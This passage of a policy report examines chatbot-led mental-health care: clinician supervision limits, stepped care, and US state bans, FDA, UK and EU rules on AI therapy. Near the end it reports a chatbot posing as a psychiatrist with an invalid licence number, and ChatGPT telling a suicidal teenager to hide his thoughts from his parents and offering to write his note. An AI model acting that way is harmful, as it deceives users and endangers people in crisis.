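Research on older digital treatments gives some support to the first two rows. Brunner, Støme and Kenter (2026), in *Therapists' time allocation in guided digital mental health interventions*, reviewed 54 studies of therapist-supported online programmes, which lasted 10.6 weeks on average. Therapists spent a median of 146 minutes and a mean of 215 minutes on each patient. At 14 to 20 minutes per patient each week, a clinician with 30 hours a week could support between 89 and 130 patients. Actual caseloads would probably be smaller, because most of the studies counted only calls, messages and monitoring. At a Norwegian clinic that Brunner and colleagues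 studied in detail, 74% of the time spent on patients went on work outside the treatment platform, such as diagnostic interviews and record-keeping.

A clinician could not cover 6,000 patients even by responding only to alerts. Alerts would fill all 30 hours of the working week, so a new one would almost always arrive while the clinician was handling another. To be free for nine alerts out of ten, the clinician can spend no more than a tenth of the week on alerts, which limits the caseload to 600. That limit also assumes that patients only have sessions while the clinician is at work.

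Oversight becomes nominal when clinicians see only what the software selects. Suppose a widower jokes in his third session that he won't be needing his winter coat this year. A clinician who heard the recording would probably ask what he meant. If the software doesn't flag the joke and the summary reads "discussed low mood, planned two activities", the clinician has no reason to ask. Clinicians may also stop reading closely after hundreds of summaries in which nothing is wrong.

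A company could reduce this problem with little extra clinician time by having clinicians read a random 5% of transcripts in full as well as the summaries. This would add 0.6 minutes per patient per week and lower each clinician's caseload from 418 to 367. Each clinician would read about 950 transcripts a year. If none of them contained a missed crisis, the rate of missed crises across all transcripts would probably be below 0.3%.

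Companies have a financial incentive to supervise less closely. ACCESS pays at most $180 for a patient's first year, which would pay for a clinician to read the summaries but not the transcripts. Even if a salaried clinician cost half as much per hour, reading every transcript would cost $190 per patient.

### Stepped care and what clinicians want

Stepped care gives people the least intensive treatment likely to work and moves them to a more intensive one if it does not. An unsupervised chatbot would belong on the lowest step, next to a workbook. A supervised service such as Unpacked would belong on the step above, and individual therapy higher still. An intake chatbot can help staff decide where a patient should start, and homework support can be useful on any step that includes a therapist.

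Chatbots could also help direct people to suitable support. *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot* describes a prototype that measured people's distress and, depending on its level, offered them breathing exercises, self-help, peer support or a crisis line. This could suit people who are in considerable distress but not yet willing to see a clinician.

Stepped care works only if someone notices when a treatment is failing. Suppose a patient starts with a PHQ-9 score of 16 and still scores 15 after six weeks of chatbot sessions. NHS services count a six-point fall as reliable improvement, so she should move to more intensive treatment. A chatbot can ask the PHQ-9 questions every week, but if she is using ChatGPT or a stand-alone app, no service receives her score. The more intensive treatment must also have places available. In City and Hackney, patients who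 moved from low-intensity to high-intensity treatment waited up to 25 weeks.

People with severe symptoms may do better if they skip the lowest steps of care. *Testing the Feasibility, Acceptability, and Potential Efficacy* reports an open trial of the Digital Clinic, which combined brief therapy with an app and a "digital navigator", a support worker who helps patients use the technology. The researchers propose a version that would give patients with more severe symptoms more clinician time from the outset, citing research in which human support made digital treatments more effective, especially for these patients. However, Werntz, Amado and colleagues (2023), in *Providing Human Support for the Use of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, describe systematic evidence for the benefits of human support across different mental-health problems as scant.

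NICE's *Eight digitally enabled therapies to treat depression and anxiety in adults* (2023) announced draft approval in England for eight digital treatments, each including support from an NHS Talking Therapies clinician.

Clinicians who advised NICE on intake chatbots welcomed better information before an assessment, but they did not want the software to make decisions. They objected to any system that turned patients away before a clinician had assessed them, and the chatbots' makers replied that their products do not do this automatically. The clinicians and patients on the panel feared that an algorithm might show staff only some of a patient's answers and lead them to the wrong diagnosis. One study found that the intake chatbot Limbic Access saved 12.7 minutes per assessment. The clinicians wanted to use that time for a better conversation with the patient rather than shorten the appointment.

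Patients seem fairly willing to accept this arrangement. Of the 433 people who answered NICE's questionnaire about NHS Talking Therapies, 82% were willing to use a digital tool before their assessment. Others found it hard to describe their symptoms to a program and preferred to talk to someone in person. The committee therefore advised services to keep their other referral routes open.

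## Laws on who may deliver AI therapy

A service like Limbic's Unpacked, in which a chatbot leads treatment under clinicians' supervision, has to satisfy both licensing law, which governs who may practise therapy, and medical-device law, which governs which products companies may sell as treatments for illness. In the United States the states write the licensing laws and the FDA enforces the device rules, so a chatbot can comply with one and break the other.

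### The wellness label

American law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the maker's advertising is strong evidence of that intention. The FDA generally leaves alone low-risk products that only promote "general wellness", such as an app that helps people relax.

Suppose two companies sell the same chatbot. One advertises it as a treatment for depression, so it needs FDA authorisation and may have to pay for trials. The other advertises it as support with stress and relationships, states that it does not treat any disorder, and starts selling it immediately. A woman whose PHQ-9 score of 18 indicates moderately severe depression can download the second app and have the same conversations.

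Ash is labelled as a wellness app. Slides by its maker, Slingshot AI, on the FDA's website say it is for "daily struggles" and is not designed to treat, track or diagnose disorders. The company recommended that the FDA keep applying its wellness guidance to such apps, arguing that the benefits of access outweigh the low remaining risk. Yet the pilot study of Ash selected people with high depression or anxiety scores and reported that their symptoms fell. The label limits what the company can promise but has little influence on who uses the app or why.

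### Therapy reserved for licensed professionals

Ruder (2026) counts seven states that ban AI therapy chatbots. Their laws differ a good deal, and two mainly restrict what companies may claim. The table also includes Utah and New York, which allow chatbots on certain conditions.

| State | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental-health chatbots must disclose that they are AI, and companies may not sell users' data |
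| Nevada | July 2025 | Companies may not offer AI built to give professional mental-health care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, including through AI |
| New York | November 2025 | Companion chatbots must detect signs of self-harm and refer users to crisis help |
| Vermont | June 2026 | Only professionals may provide mental-health services, except in approved research |
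| Tennessee | July 2026 | Companies may not present AI as a qualified mental-health professional |
| Maine | July 2026 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, including through AI |
| Colorado | August 2026 | Companies may not present AI as psychotherapy, and therapists may not leave it alone with clients |
| Rhode Island | January 2027 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, including through AI |

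The dates for the 2026 laws come from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). Rhode Island's date is disputed, because *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026) lists its law as in force since June 2026.

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental health. The word "improve" makes this broader than the definition of a medical device, so a disclaimer that an app treats no disorder may not protect its maker. The Act exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, but it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as self-help material. The state's professional regulator can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation.

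Licensed therapists in Illinois may still use AI for some of their work:

| A therapist may use AI to | A therapist may not let AI |
|---|---|
| Schedule appointments and send reminders | Make therapeutic decisions on its own |
| Handle bills and insurance claims | Communicate therapeutically with clients |
| Prepare records and therapy notes | Produce treatment plans that the therapist has not reviewed and approved |
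| Analyse anonymised data and find referrals | Detect emotions or mental states |

If the therapist records or transcribes a session for this purpose, the client must first agree in writing to that specific use. Accepting general terms of service is not enough.

The uses banned in the second column include much of what the previous section described as promising. Therapeutic communication includes offering guidance or reassurance to a client in a professional setting. A therapist in Illinois therefore probably could not give clients Limbic Care for practice between sessions, as NHS clinicians did. The client could still ask ChatGPT for help with the same exercise, without the therapist's instructions. Read literally, the ban on detecting mental states would also stop a therapist from using software that flags suicidal messages.

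The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies from offering AI that is "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional care if a person did it. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, so this rule seems not to cover it. A second rule, which could still apply, bars companies from knowingly programming a chatbot to imply that it can provide professional care. Slingshot AI's slides show an unnamed general-purpose chatbot answering "yes" when a user asks whether it can act like a therapist, although it adds that it has no licence. Nevada can fine a company up to $15,000 per violation. The law also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental-health work of school counsellors, psychologists and social workers.

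Maine's law, which JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) summarises, has the same central rule as Illinois's, and Moen describes Rhode Island's as an almost word-for-word copy. Vermont's is more permissive. According to DHInsights, it lets professionals use AI tools that meet federal health-privacy rules if they first review and approve any mental-health services. A therapist could do this for a fixed set of exercises, but it is harder to see how they could approve a generative chatbot's replies in advance.

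The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1195* is stricter with therapists than with companies. A therapist may not let AI communicate therapeutically with a client unless the therapist takes part in real time, and reading the transcript afterwards does not count. This rules out supervision that lets one clinician cover hundreds of patients. A company may sell a chatbot, but it may not claim that the chatbot provides psychotherapy, that its output is equivalent to a licensed therapist's services, or that conversations are as confidential as therapy.

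Colorado exempts tools for self-help, journaling and therapeutic homework if they do not diagnose or treat disorders and clearly state that they are no substitute for clinical care. It also exempts products that the FDA has authorised or chosen not to act against, but only if they do not diagnose or treat mental disorders. The FDA usually regulates a product as a device because its maker intends it to diagnose or treat something, so the second exemption seems to cover very little.

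### Rules about claims and conduct

Tennessee's one-sentence law regulates advertising. Companies there can offer a chatbot for people with depression as long as they do not represent it as a qualified mental-health professional or as able to act as one. Moen says the penalty is $5,000 per violation and that individuals can sue.

Utah regulates mental-health chatbots as a consumer product. According to Lopopolo's *U.S. states are all over the map* (2026), a chatbot must identify itself as AI before the first use, after a week or more without use, and whenever a user asks. Companies may not sell what users type or use it to choose which advertisements to show them. A company that files a detailed safety policy with the state gains a defence if someone accuses it of practising therapy without a licence. Unlike the bans, this gives companies a reason to put their safeguards in writing.

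New York's rules apply to companion chatbots, which act as a friend or romantic partner. Every three hours, these chatbots must remind users that the chatbot is not human. The state can fine an operator $15,000 a day. In October 2026 New York added a law that bars developers from giving minors chatbots with any of 12 categories of unsafe features, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

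California nearly joined the states with bans. Its legislature passed SB 903, which would have reserved psychotherapy for licensed professionals, by 40 votes to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he thought the restrictions were too broad, in particular a requirement that professionals directly approve routine screening results. That requirement would have applied to an intake chatbot that scores the PHQ-9.

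Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing work that the law reserves for licensed clinicians and brings health-care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law. He also signed a law on companion chatbots and minors. It requires independent child-safety audits and lets families sue if a violation harms a child, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

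States can also act under existing laws. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI for the unlicensed practice of medicine. Lopopolo reports that a chatbot called "Emilie" presented itself as a psychiatrist to a state investigator posing as a patient, gave a licence number that the state considers invalid, and offered to assess whether medication might help.

### The FDA and the TEMPO pilot

The FDA had not authorised any generative AI product for a mental-health condition by late September 2026. Its list of AI devices then held 1,614 entries, according to *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on a mental-health app's website. The closest products are prescription programs that do not hold conversations. One is Motivista, which the agency cleared in July for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as loss of motivation.

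In November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, for advice on generative AI in mental health. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of every kind. The paper sets no rules. In it, the FDA asked for views on how to assess risk, what evidence to require before sale, and how to monitor products afterwards. Patients, health-care providers and companies had sent hundreds of comments by early November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

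The FDA is meanwhile letting some companies treat patients with unauthorised products. Its pilot programme, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), covers devices for patients in ACCESS, Medicare's test of fixed yearly payments. For the companies it selects, the FDA intends not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale and the rules for experimental devices. In return, the companies collect data on how patients do and later apply for authorisation (JD Supra, *TEMPO pilot enrollment begins*). The FDA plans to admit about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, one of which covers depression and anxiety.

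Under the main safeguards of the FDA's digital device pilot, as listed in Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2*, the devices must pose no serious risk, a clinician must supervise the treatment, and patients must consent after learning that the device is part of the pilot. Four companies had joined by 21 August, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot*. Two of them offer mental-health products. Limbic offers Unpacked, and SonderMind offers an app for adults with moderate depression or anxiety who are also having therapy or taking medication.

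TEMPO should produce much better safety information than the small trials done so far, because companies have to report what happens to ordinary patients. It will be less useful for measuring benefit unless the FDA compares these patients with similar people who did not use the device.

The FDA's leniency applies only to its own rules. A clinician who supervised Unpacked for a patient in Illinois would still appear to break the state's ban on AI that communicates therapeutically with clients, even though Medicare would pay for the service.

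### The United Kingdom and the European Union

A ban like Illinois's would be hard to base on British licensing law, because anyone in the UK may call themselves a counsellor or psychotherapist. The law reserves only some titles, such as clinical psychologist, for registered practitioners. The UK therefore relies mainly on medical device law, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces. As in the United States, whether software counts as a device depends largely on the purpose its maker intends for it. NICE separately assesses products that the NHS uses, such as Limbic Access.

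Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before the company can sell it. However, the regulation's preamble excludes software for lifestyle and well-being purposes, so companies can avoid these rules in Europe too by labelling a chatbot a wellness product. Each member state makes its own licensing law. Germany, for example, reserves the title of psychotherapist for licensed practitioners. The EU's AI Act, like Utah's law, requires chatbots to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI.

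### The dispute over the bans

Supporters of the bans point first to deception. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903* (2026) describes concerns that chatbots were claiming to be licensed doctors and psychologists. A user who believes such a claim may follow advice she would otherwise question. But a law like Tennessee's would address the deception by banning the claim while leaving the chatbot available.

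A better argument for a full ban is that nobody is responsible for what a chatbot does. The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, which campaigned for that state's law, objects in NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada* to products that offer therapy without credentials, oversight or accountability. A therapist can lose her licence, while a family that sues a chatbot company has to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. This argument is strong against an unsupervised app but much weaker against a service whose licensed clinicians remain responsible for each patient, yet Illinois and Colorado restrict those clinicians too.

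Deaths have driven much of the political support for the bans. AM 1460 The Answer's *Colorado Senate OKs limits on AI in healthcare, youth issues* reports that the state's bill followed several suicides by people who had confided in chatbots. In one case, according to testimony to Congress, ChatGPT told a 16-year-old not to tell his parents about his suicidal thoughts and offered to write his suicide note. Nevada's ban doesn't seem to cover ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, and Colorado's law would restrict only how its maker describes it. New York's crisis rule addresses the problem more directly, but it applies only to companion chatbots.

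Therapists also have a financial interest in the bans. One stated aim of the Illinois law is to protect the jobs of the state's mental-health providers, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois enacts act prohibiting AI therapy* (2025). The sponsors of California's bill included associations of therapists and psychologists and a health workers' union (California Legislature, *SB 903*). That interest does not make their arguments wrong, and the companies on the other side have one too.

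Opponents argue that the bans take away help without replacing it. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, warns in *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* that the law could prematurely deny residents a safe and effective treatment. The evidence that chatbots are safe and effective is weaker than that implies, but alternatives are scarce. Senator Steve Padilla's office acknowledges in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release supporting the California bill, that nearly a third of the state's residents live in areas with too few providers.

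A ban on purpose-built chatbots could increase harm if their users move to general-purpose ones. The discussion of harms used invented rates, in which 2% of people who use a purpose-built chatbot get a harmful reply in a year, compared with 5% of those who use a general-purpose one. At these rates, a purpose-built chatbot with 1,000 users gives 20 of them a harmful reply. If it is banned and 600 of its users switch to ChatGPT, 30 get one there. The ban reduces harm only if fewer than 400 switch. This calculation leaves out the benefits lost by people who stop using chatbots and the gains of those who find a therapist instead.

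The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that some therapy apps had blocked users in states with bans, while others had changed nothing and were waiting for the law to become clearer. To estimate how many of the blocked users moved to a general-purpose chatbot, moved to a therapist or used neither, researchers could survey people in Illinois and in neighbouring states without a ban, such as Indiana, and compare how their use of chatbots and therapists has changed since 2025.

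Bans can also make it harder to find out whether chatbots work. The Illinois Act has no exemption for research, so a university in Chicago would risk a fine for running the most needed trial, in which some patients receive therapy from a chatbot and others from a person. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add an exemption for clinical studies. Vermont and Colorado already allow research overseen by an ethics board.
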